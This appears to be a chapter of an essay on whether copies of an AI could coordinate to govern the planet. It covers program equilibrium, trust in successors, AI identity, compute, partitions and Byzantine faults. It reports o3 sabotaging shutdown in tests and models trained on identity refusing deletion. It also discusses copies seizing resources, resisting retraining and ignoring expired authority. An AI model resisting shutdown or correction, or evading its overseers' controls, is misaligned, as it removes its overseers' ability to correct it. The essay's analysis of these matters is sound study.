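Copies would not need to guess at each other's choices if they could inspect each other first. Tennenholtz (2004) studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which replacing either one would lower its player's expected payoff.

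The simplest cooperative example is a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get two days each. A player who replaces one of them with anything else faces a defector and gets one day at most, so neither player gains by switching. This works even in a single game between selfish players, but adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though comments don't affect how code runs. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would split into incompatible cliques that defect against each other.

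A more tolerant program would look at what the other one does. It could simulate the other program, but if the other program also simulates it, neither simulation ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. If the proof system proves only true statements, no program can get FairBot to share the server and then seize it.

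When FairBot meets another FairBot, the outcome isn't obvious, because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore find their proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and treats the pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium.

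Because FairBot relies on its opponent's behaviour, two versions can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. A practical version could search only proofs up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues note that two such versions still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw and describe a stricter program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. In a planetary government, a PrudentBot would exploit the most obedient copies, for example by taking the server of a copy that shared it with everyone.

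These programs give the centre no special protection. If the port copy and the inland copy both gain by exaggerating how many servers they need, being able to verify each other's intentions will help them keep their claims consistent.

### Copies that have diverged or cannot check

CliqueBot's rule is hard to apply to language models. Two copies could compare their weights quickly by exchanging short digital fingerprints of the files, but the weights would still match if one copy had read something that persuaded it to seize the server. If the copies compared their contexts as well, any two that had done different work would fail the test. Barasz and colleagues consider giving each program a list of acceptable partners, but somebody has to write the list in advance. A centre could list a few tested starting states, but not every context a copy might have after a week of work.

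FairBot can tolerate such differences, but it needs a proof about what the other copy will do, and nobody can produce one for a large language model. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone can examine a model's billions of weights and still have little idea what they mean. The mathematical version of the game also guarantees that the code a program reads is the code that will run, whereas a copy on another continent could send one file and run a different one.

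FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other player will cooperate, so two honest FairBots that couldn't verify each other would both defect, and each would run for one day. A copy could relax the rule and cooperate on strong evidence without a proof, but then a good enough imitation could exploit it.

### Trusting a successor

A centre that starts new copies has to decide whether to trust minds that don't exist yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to mean that an agent makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The original agent needs some reason to think that later versions will keep goals like its own.

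Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found a difficulty for agents that take an action only if they can prove it is safe. Suppose the centre is such an agent and wants to hand a province to a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. If the centre had to check every future decision beforehand, it might as well govern the province itself, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the centre would have to prove that its own proofs are always reliable.

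Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. FairBot had to prove this for only one statement, about its own behaviour, and its design made that possible. The centre would have to prove it for every statement the successor might ever prove, including ones the centre has not proved itself. It can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could vouch only for a still weaker one, so each successor in a long line would be able to prove less than the one before.

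The difficulty comes from demanding proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't show that such agents would preserve their goals. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its particular situation. Language models don't wait for proofs before acting, so the 2013 result does not show that they will be unable to trust their successors, only that having the same powers of reasoning does not guarantee trust.

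In practice a centre would test its subordinates and limit what they could do. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of companies to audit other AIs and to give broad powers only to those they are sure share their goals, because a mistake could give an AI with different goals control of the company's assets. They also expect companies that delegate badly to run out of money, while better-organised ones survive. A planetary government would have no competitors, so it would not benefit from this selection.

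### What a copy counts as itself

The payoff table treated the port copy and the inland copy as separate players. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, argues that game theory's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a player. It suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence for points. Staging a fight is easy, but a real one is almost impossible because the person moving each hand knows too much about what the other will do. If the two copies are likewise one player, the dilemma disappears, and that player chooses whichever arrangement gives it the most total server time.

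The essay takes its name from Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. It can be considered many trees or one, depending on whether you count trunks or root systems. A cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but no connection to the roots. The port and inland copies resemble two such cuttings if they have the same weights but no shared memory.

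An AI copy could identify with its running process and current context, its weights, the whole family of models that its developer keeps updating, or its character, the stable personality that users recognise. *The Pando Problem* notes that one set of weights can support several characters, such as a helpful one and a sneaky one, and that further training could probably recreate a character fairly well in a different model. So a copy that cared about its character might regard a copy with the same weights but a different character as a stranger, and a different model with the same character as itself. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, refers to experiments with six such identities, which also include the collective of running copies and the model with its surrounding software. According to *The Artificial Self*, models generally prefer coherent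 identities, but different models tend towards different ones.

What a copy identifies with matters for control, because it determines what the copy would treat as a loss. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, the authorities blame Anna. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But suppose each twin is content so long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, and the authorities can deter the pair only by punishing both. Similarly, the threat of a reset might deter a copy that identifies with its running process, but it would mean little to one that identifies with its weights, which survive the reset.

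A copy's resistance to shutdown should also depend on whether its self-interest extends to other copies. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. But the same instruction also said that the models would never run again, which may have made shutdown seem more serious in general.

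Hao and Ho tested the boundary more directly by training five openly available models to draw it in different places. They wrote short dialogues that stated only what "I" refers to, with no preferences or plans, and used them to train separate versions of each model to identify with its weights, running instance, model family, goal or preferences. They then asked the models to make choices in situations they described. The versions that identified with their weights refused to let a maintainer replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. But when an identical copy would continue elsewhere, they agreed to their own shutdown in 74% of answers, compared with 47% for the original models. When an unrelated model would take over, they agreed only 18% of the time.

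The versions that identified with their goal accepted an identical replacement in 95% of answers. This is close to the willingness to be deleted that Shulman hoped to find in emulations, and a few statements about identity were enough to produce it. The models were choosing in written scenarios and might behave differently under real pressure. The results still suggest that a centre could train its copies to have self-conceptions that make conflict over a server less likely. Each of these self-conceptions has a drawback, though. For example, a copy that identifies with its weights gives up the server readily but objects to retraining, which the centre may need to do to correct a fault.

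A purely selfish copy might also be satisfied if its twin survived. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes an intuition called identical copy immortality: once one copy of a mind exists, further copies add little value. But this intuition concerns minds that are exactly alike, and the port and inland copies began to differ when they read their first files.

### When a lineage gains from copies that act differently

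Copies whose goals don't conflict can also act differently, and the population may grow faster as a result. Lo and Zhao's draft paper *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) models the growth of AI lineages, which are groups of copies that share an inherited policy. In each generation, every copy either spends some of its resources on a service to humans or puts them all into making more copies. The policy sets the probability of helping, and each copy makes its own random choice. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, disables the whole lineage at once. Humans then restore some copies, favouring those that helped.

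In one example, a shock occurs in 5% of generations, and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. In normal generations, a copy that doesn't help leaves two successors, while a copy that helps leaves 1.8. After a shock, humans replace each helpful copy with one successor and restore none of the others.

- If no copy helps, the lineage dies out at the first shock.
- If every copy helps, it grows by about 75% per generation in the long run.
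- If half of them help, it grows by about 78%, because it gives up less in normal times and still has survivors after a shock.

Over a hundred generations, that small difference makes the mixed lineage about five times as large as the one in which every copy helps.

Lo and Zhao show that when humans restore only helpful copies and the AI cannot restore itself, the best share of helpful copies is the probability of a shock divided by the loss from helping, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, that is 0.05/0.10, or one half. A mixture is no longer best if humans also reward helpful copies enough in normal times to make up for the loss, because then every copy should help. If humans often restore the wrong copies, or the AI can largely restore itself, no copy should help.

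The advantage also disappears if all copies in a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The lineage then never has both unhelpful copies to speed up its growth and helpful ones to survive a shock, so its best policy is normally to help always or never. A central command could avoid this problem by ordering half its copies to help and the other half not to.

The model supports the claim that a mixed lineage can outgrow a uniform one, but only when the mixture is of actions. The copies all have the same policy, and nothing in the model gives them different goals or sets them against each other. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. The result also depends on humans being able to choose which copies return after a failure. With a shock in 2% of generations and a 10% cost of helping,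 the advantage of helping disappears once the AI's capacity to restore its own copies reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. An AI that already governed the planet would probably be well past that point.

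## Computing power, delay and broken links

An AI can restore lost copies, or put new ones into every ministry, only if it has chips to run them on. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post, estimates the number from two quantities, which amounts to a division:

number of copies = installed AI computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs

Researchers know the top number to within perhaps a few tens of percent, but estimates of the bottom number differ by a factor of ten or more.

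### How many copies could run

The usual unit for installed computing power is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cites a Stanford report for a figure of 17.1 million in early 2026.

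A crude way to get the other number is to assume that a copy needs as much computing power as a human brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* describes this method, using 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. An H100 chip performs about that many, so the world's chips could have run about 17 million copies in early 2026. But nobody knows the brain's figure well. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible on one approach. A language model also may not need the same amount of computing power as a brain. For OpenAI's computers, the brain method gave about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's own method.

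Memory often matters more than arithmetic when chips run actual models. The chips have to hold the model's weights and, for each running copy, a KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess its whole context for every new token. Copies on the same machine can share the weights, but copies with different contexts each need their own cache.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists 20.7 terabytes of fast memory for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, one of Nvidia's newer models. Suppose an AI has a trillion weights stored at four bits each, which takes half a terabyte, and each copy needs a 40-gigabyte cache. The rack then has room for about 500 copies, or seven per chip. The chips read memory at 576 terabytes per second and must read nearly all of it each time the copies write one token each, so each copy writes at most about 28 tokens per second.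 The 21,000 such racks that Epoch counted as sold would hold about 10 million copies.

If the centre trained every copy separately, each would need its own half terabyte of weights, and only 38 would fit in the rack. Engineers can reduce the storage needed by saving only a small set of changes for each copy. Hardware limits still give a centre a strong reason to keep all its copies on the same weights, even though this exposes them to shared failure.

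The most careful published estimate also starts from memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, which is what "copy" means here. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, so the choice of model changes the number of copies more than the uncertainty in the frontier estimate does.

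These projections show what the chips could do, but slow construction of data centres may keep some of them idle, and real performance can fall short. The news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes an index that Epoch uses to compare chips for this kind of work. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. The index is also calculated for a context of 262,000 tokens, and a copy that filled a million-token context could need nearly four times the cache.

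Other trends increase the number of copies that could run. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. A centre could spend the savings on more copies or on cleverer ones.

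For comparison, the public sector accounts for about 16% of employment in an average country, according to the World Bank's Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators. With about 3.5 billion workers worldwide, that would be 560 million people. But the average gives small countries as much weight as India, so the true total could be nearer 400 million. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that basis, Li and Bye equate their range for frontier models with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Both estimates of the world's public sector fall within that range.

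Comparing hours overstates what the copies could do, though, because public employees include nurses, soldiers and road crews, whose jobs require physical work. An hour of a model's work may also be better or worse than an hour of a person's. The estimate also assumes the AI would have every chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With a quarter of the projected chips, an AI could run 8 to 43 million copies, which would work as many hours as 35 to 180 million people. That might still cover much of the world's government desk work, so the first of the four conditions, enough copies, looks achievable by the end of the decade.

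### Electricity, factories and repair

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's worldwide figures, over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, give roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. If a copy needs one H100-equivalent, 100 million copies would draw 70 to 110 gigawatts, or 2–3% of the electricity the world generates.

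NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, on a benchmark that replays recorded programming tasks. This is a manufacturer's best case, but even a fraction of that gain would keep electricity from being the main limit on a worldwide scale.

The local supply of computing power is more fragile. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI (2026). If each copy needed the equivalent of one H100, a power failure there would stop 1.5 million AI officials at once.

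New chips come from a very narrow supply chain. They need logic circuits from the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025. Much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan. A war or an earthquake there might stop the AI from adding more copies, even if every existing copy kept running.

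Existing chips also wear out. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that faulty chips or faulty memory on the chips interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. If every such fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, half the stock would be gone in a little over seven years. The real loss would be slower, because a restart or repair will have fixed some of the faults. Data centres also need people to repair pumps, transformers and cables. Until robots can do this work and run the chip factories, an AI in charge of every ministry would still depend on human technicians, who could refuse to cooperate.

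### How far away the centre is

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Places on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 km apart, so a signal between them takes at least 100 milliseconds each way, or 200 for a round trip. Real cables bend round coastlines and pass through switching equipment, so a round trip between distant continents can take closer to 300 milliseconds.

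A delay of 200 milliseconds hardly matters for a copy that writes 28 tokens per second, since it would write only about six tokens in that time. The delay matters more for faster copies. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. For a copy that fast, waiting 200 milliseconds would be like a person waiting ten seconds. Making copies faster therefore makes them harder to coordinate, much as moving them farther apart would.

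A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer take 6 to 44 minutes. An AI thinking at 50 times human speed could do the equivalent of a day and a half of human thinking during the longest wait. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between the two planets and disrupts radio contact for about two weeks.

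A centre on Earth can decide something itself if there is time for the report to come in, the centre to think, and the order to go out.

| Decision | Time available | Site on Earth | Site on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a power line after a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Local copy or simple device | Local copy or simple device |
| Brake a train before an obstacle | Seconds | Local copy | Local copy |
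| Replace the output of a failed power station | Seconds to minutes | Centre possible, local copy safer | Local copy |
| Evacuate a district before a storm | Hours | Centre | Centre, if the warning comes early |
| Move a grain reserve | Days | Centre | Centre |
| Set a budget | Months | Centre | Centre |

On Earth, then, distance forces the centre to delegate only split-second reactions, but the volume of information forces it to delegate much more. If 100 million copies each sent a report of 200 words a day, the centre would receive 20 billion words, enough to fill the million-token contexts of about 27,000 copies. No single copy could read it all, so the centre would have to either consist of many copies that each knew part of the news, or work from summaries and leave most decisions to the copies on the spot. Epoch AI similarly suggests that automated research could be limited by the difficulty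 of dividing work among millions of AI researchers and combining the results.

### When the links break

A copy can run far from the place it governs, and at present it would often have to. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation, and they concentrate it in large data centres. If the copy governing a port runs on another continent, a broken cable cuts the port off from it. The centre could install hardware at the port so that the copy runs there, but the same break would then cut the copy off from the centre.

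Computer scientists call a break like this a partition. In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that a partition forces any system that keeps the same data in several places to choose between consistency and availability. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a precise version in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), showing that no system can guarantee both if the network may lose messages. They call a system consistent if it behaves as though there were only one copy of the data, so that anyone who reads an entry gets the latest completed change. They call it available if every working site eventually answers every request it receives.

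In the proof, the sites are divided into two groups, and every message between them is lost. Someone asks the first group to change an entry from 0 to 1. An available system has to complete the request without hearing from the second group. Then someone asks the second group for the entry. It must answer too, but it has no news of the change, so it answers 0, just as it would if nobody had asked for the change. The system is therefore inconsistent.

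Suppose five sites each keep a copy of the ledger for a grain reserve of 900 tonnes. A storm cuts the cables, leaving three sites connected to one another and to the centre. The other two, both in the inland province, can reach only each other. The centre's side sends 600 tonnes to the coast. An hour later an inland town asks for 600 tonnes, and the two inland sites' ledger still shows 900 tonnes, although only 300 remain.

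If they approve the request, the system will have promised 1,200 tonnes of grain when it has only 900. If they wait for the cable, the town goes without grain that might have been available. Answering that they don't know may be honest, but it also leaves the town without grain.

Unlike an ordinary database, the inland copy of an AI can guess what the centre decided by considering what it would have done in the centre's place. It may often guess right, but it can't be sure, because the centre is acting on reports from the coast that the inland copy has never seen.

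The sites can prepare for a partition by dividing some of the grain in advance. For example, each of the five sites could be allowed to give out 100 tonnes without asking the others, while the remaining 400 would need a joint decision by at least three sites. After the partition, the two inland sites could release 200 tonnes immediately and the other three could release up to 700, so the total would never exceed 900. Gilbert and Lynch's result still holds, since the inland sites would have to refuse or postpone the rest of the town's request. The drawback is that in normal times, a site with urgent needs would have to ask before using grain reserved for another site.

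Banks already do something like this. Brewer's *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012) describes cash machines that keep paying out, up to a fixed limit, when they lose contact with the bank. The bank accepts a bounded loss and settles the accounts afterwards.

A government could let cut-off copies use some powers but not others. They might keep running hospitals and pumping water, because the centre can later correct mistakes there, at least in part. They should wait for contact before opening a dam or starting a war, because those actions can't be undone. But in some emergencies waiting is irreversible too, such as when a flood will reach a town before the cable is repaired. The centre has to decide beforehand whether copies in that position should act and risk being wrong, or do nothing.

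### Majorities and expiring authority

The two inland sites need a rule for determining that they must stop. The standard rule is a quorum, a minimum number of sites that must agree before a decision counts. With five sites, the quorum is usually three. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one site, so a later group always includes a site that took part in the earlier decision and can report it. Two sites that can reach only each other cannot form a quorum, so they must stop even if they cannot detect what happened to the other three.

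This rule still works if any two of the five sites fail. In general, a group needs 2*f* + 1 members to keep working after *f* of them have stopped. But if the storm splits the sites into groups of two, two and one, no group has the three sites needed to make a decision until a cable is repaired, even though all five sites are still working.

Quorums also take time. With sites spread round the world, each joint decision takes at least one round trip to the second-nearest other site, and often more. If three sites are on Earth and two on Mars, the Earth sites can decide on their own, but the Martian sites need a vote from Earth. Giving Mars the majority would only make Earth wait for Mars instead. A colony that had to govern itself through a quorum on another planet would spend much of its time waiting, so it would need wide powers of its own.

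A quorum settles who may make new decisions, but not what happens when a copy that already has authority loses contact. The inland copy, for example, may hold the sole right to command the province's water system. If it stops responding, the centre can't tell whether it has stopped running or only lost its connection. If the centre appoints a successor at once and the inland copy is still running, both may give orders to the same dam.

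In *Leases* (1989), Cary Gray and David Cheriton described a remedy for computer files in which authority expires unless it is renewed. The inland copy could, for example, hold command of the water system for 24 hours at a time and normally renew it every hour. If contact breaks, the copy stays in command until its last renewal expires. The centre waits until then to appoint a successor.

The length of the lease is a compromise. If a break lasts three days, a copy with a 24-hour lease leaves the province without lawful command for about two of them. A copy with a seven-day lease can keep working throughout the break, but if its machine has been destroyed or it has turned against the centre, the centre may have to wait up to a week for the lease to expire. The clocks of the copy and the centre must also nearly agree. A clock that runs 0.02% slow loses about two minutes in a week, so the centre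 should wait slightly longer than the lease.

An honest copy will stop when its lease expires, but a copy that no longer accepts the centre's authority can ignore the date unless the dam's own controls check it and reject expired orders. The digital certificates that Arbel and colleagues proposed for AI companies could carry such a date. Somebody has to build the check into every dam, port and power station, and keep the copies from removing it. With the checks in place, short leases give the centre real power over a disloyal copy, because the copy has to keep returning for permission, but they also give that power to anyone who can cut the cable between them.

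### Copies that lie

The faults described so far only make a site fall silent. A copy that has been hacked, or whose aims have changed, might instead send conflicting messages to the port and the capital. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), and engineers have called such faults Byzantine ever since.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of the officers, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order. The lieutenants can tell each other what order they received, but the messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what he heard.

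With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any plan. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant was told to retreat and has to obey for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

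Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what he heard and follows the majority of the three reports he now has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they pass on his contradictory orders truthfully, end up with the same three reports and reach the same conclusion. Lamport and his colleagues proved in general that, with unsigned messages, agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. The grain ledger's five sites could keep working if a storm knocked out two of them, but they can tolerate only one site that sends false messages, and tolerating two would take seven sites.

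If nobody can forge a signature, the loyal officers can agree however many traitors there are, because a commander who signs two different orders proves himself a traitor. This assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so that silence is evidence of a fault. On a network where a message may be delayed indefinitely, tolerating *f* traitors again takes at least 3*f* + 1 sites, even with signatures, as Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1988. The reason is again the overlap between groups. Seven sites with two possible traitors can't wait for more than five replies, because the traitors may never reply. Any two groups of five share at least three sites, and at least one of those is honest. With six sites, two groups of four may share only two, and both could be traitors.

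All of these results take *f* as given. An engineer has to estimate how many members could plausibly fail together, which is hard to do for copies of one AI. A hundred copies can tolerate 33 faulty ones. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of 34 or more would be under one in 10⁴⁰. But suppose that on one day in a thousand, a text appears that corrupts any copy that reads it. If all hundred read it, *f* jumps from about one to a hundred. Adding more copies would not help, just as adding judges with a shared blind spot did not improve their vote. An attacker who knew such a text would need to show it to only 34 of the hundred. The corrupted copies would sign with their own keys, so all the signatures would be genuine.

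Using several models could limit the damage. If all copies of one model may fail together, the formula requires each model to supply less than a third of the members, so an assembly needs at least four different models. The models would also have to fail separately, and the evidence on judges from different makers was discouraging. Software engineers met this problem long before language models. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

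### A planet-wide ledger

Engineers can already keep distant copies of data in agreement when machines may stop working but don't send false information. Google's database Spanner does this across continents. *Spanner* (2012), by James Corbett, Jeffrey Dean and colleagues, describes a design meant to grow to millions of machines in hundreds of data centres. Each piece of data has several replicas, and a majority must accept any change. Each group of replicas has a leader with a renewable lease, ten seconds long by default. One of Spanner's first large users, Google's advertising business, kept five replicas of its data, three on the east coast of the United States and two on the west coast. A broken link between the coasts would have split the replicas three to two, as in the grain ledger example.

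Spanner also has to put changes from all over the world into a single order, although no two clocks agree exactly. Its data centres have GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and a machine that checks the time gets an interval that contains the true time, usually a few milliseconds wide. The machine waits until the whole interval has passed before it makes a change visible, so no change that begins afterwards, anywhere in the world, can receive an earlier timestamp.

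Gilbert and Lynch's proof still applies. In a partition, replicas that cannot reach a majority stop accepting changes. Brewer, who later joined Google, wrote in *Spanner, TrueTime and the CAP Theorem* (2017) that this rarely mattered, because Google runs its own network with many spare routes. Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. An AI that controlled the world's cables might do as well on Earth, except perhaps during war or sabotage, when a government most needs its orders to arrive.

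Spanner depends on its machines following their program, which is mostly a safe assumption for a database. Replicas that start in the same state and run the same commands in the same order end in the same state, because each command has only one possible result. Copies of a language model can respond differently to the same command, because their contexts differ and their output is partly random.

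A planetary ledger could establish that at noon on Sunday the centre ordered a third of the inland grain sent to the coast, and that the port copy and the inland copy both received the order, so neither could deny it later. But the ledger would not settle whether the order meant a third of all the grain in the stores or a third of what was left after the town had eaten, or whether the inland copy would load the trucks.

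## What governments, firms and living bodies show about control

A state has to get its officials and soldiers to serve one purpose, as a firm does with its employees and an animal does with its cells. Each comparison is useful only if whatever makes control succeed or fail there also exists in copies of an AI.

### What a central planner cannot know

In the first half of the twentieth century, economists argued over whether a state could plan a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises claimed that without private ownership there would be no market prices for machines and materials, and so no way to compare methods of production. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up.

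In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He wrote that finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the facts about resources and wants, but nobody does. A group of experts might hold the scientific knowledge. The rest is knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Each person has a little of it, and it soon goes out of date.

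The centre could ask for reports, but Hayek objected that these would arrive as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A centre may learn that a province holds 900 tonnes of grain but not that the road to one of the stores floods every March. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions that depend on such details.

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supply it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users everywhere then economise on tin, most of them without ever learning why the price rose.

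An AI can station a copy locally, so the inland copy in the grain example will know about the road. But that knowledge is then only in that copy's context, and the copy can pass it to the centre only in a report short enough to read. Hayek's argument for delegating decisions therefore applies to copies too, however loyal they are.

Hayek also suggested how a centre could delegate. Even a single mind with all the data, he wrote, would not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number for its importance and use those numbers to adjust. The centre could announce that a tonne of grain delivered to the coast is worth 300 units and that transport costs 50, instead of ordering a third of the grain sent there. The inland copy would then send any grain worth less than 250 units locally and keep the rest. The centre would not need to know about individual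 wells or roads.

### Whether computers change the answer

By the 1960s Lange thought computers had settled the matter. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts that he called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age, and that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed to the Soviet authorities a nationwide computer network for allocating resources. The Soviet Union never built the full network.

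Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, argue that technology has made Hayek's examples out of date. He thought only people in the shipping trade could know about half-empty journeys, but American Airlines centralised that kind of knowledge with its SABRE booking system, and now anyone can look up flights between almost any two cities. Firms also record their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which they could easily send to a planner.

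They also think Hayek expected too much of prices. If tin costs more because miners are on strike, a manufacturer should probably wait. If the mines are nearly exhausted, it should redesign its products. The price is the same in both cases, so the manufacturer needs to know why it rose. Firms also respond to quantities, and a supermarket probably changes its warehouse orders much more often than its prices. This criticism supports the case for an AI planner, because a centre can send each copy a paragraph of explanation along with the price, with almost no extra effort.

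A correspondent quoted by Cockshott (1997) on a mailing list objected that markets not only calculate but also force people to reveal private information, such as how they produce a good and how much they value it. A farmer who expects the government to take a third of the grain he declares has a reason to declare less. Soviet factory managers had the same reason to understate what they could produce. Copies that share the centre's goal would have no reason to mislead it, which would remove a serious weakness of earlier planned economies. But farmers would still have a reason to hide grain, and the inland copy can't report grain it doesn't know about.

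*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case for centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's position by turning unwritten local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own and copy, and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data than a human staff could.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, like a café chain and the people who run its branches. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Another number, α, is the share of that value which the manager could obtain without the headquarters. Suppose there are *N* similar branches and the headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

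λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 branches and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if the headquarters can handle ten branches, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. AI raises *K*, which makes the condition easier to meet. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better in cases that fail it.

In this model, unlike in Hayek's argument, local ownership helps because a manager who owns her café has more to gain from learning about the neighbourhood, since she could still profit from the knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. A copy that wants nothing for itself doesn't need that incentive, so the model favours central control of copies even more than of people. But Hayek was mainly concerned with using knowledge before it goes out of date, and removing the incentive problem doesn't solve that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss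 such delays separately. They expect that even an economy run entirely by AI might leave some decisions to local systems, partly because no plan can foresee every situation, especially when the machines keep creating new ones.

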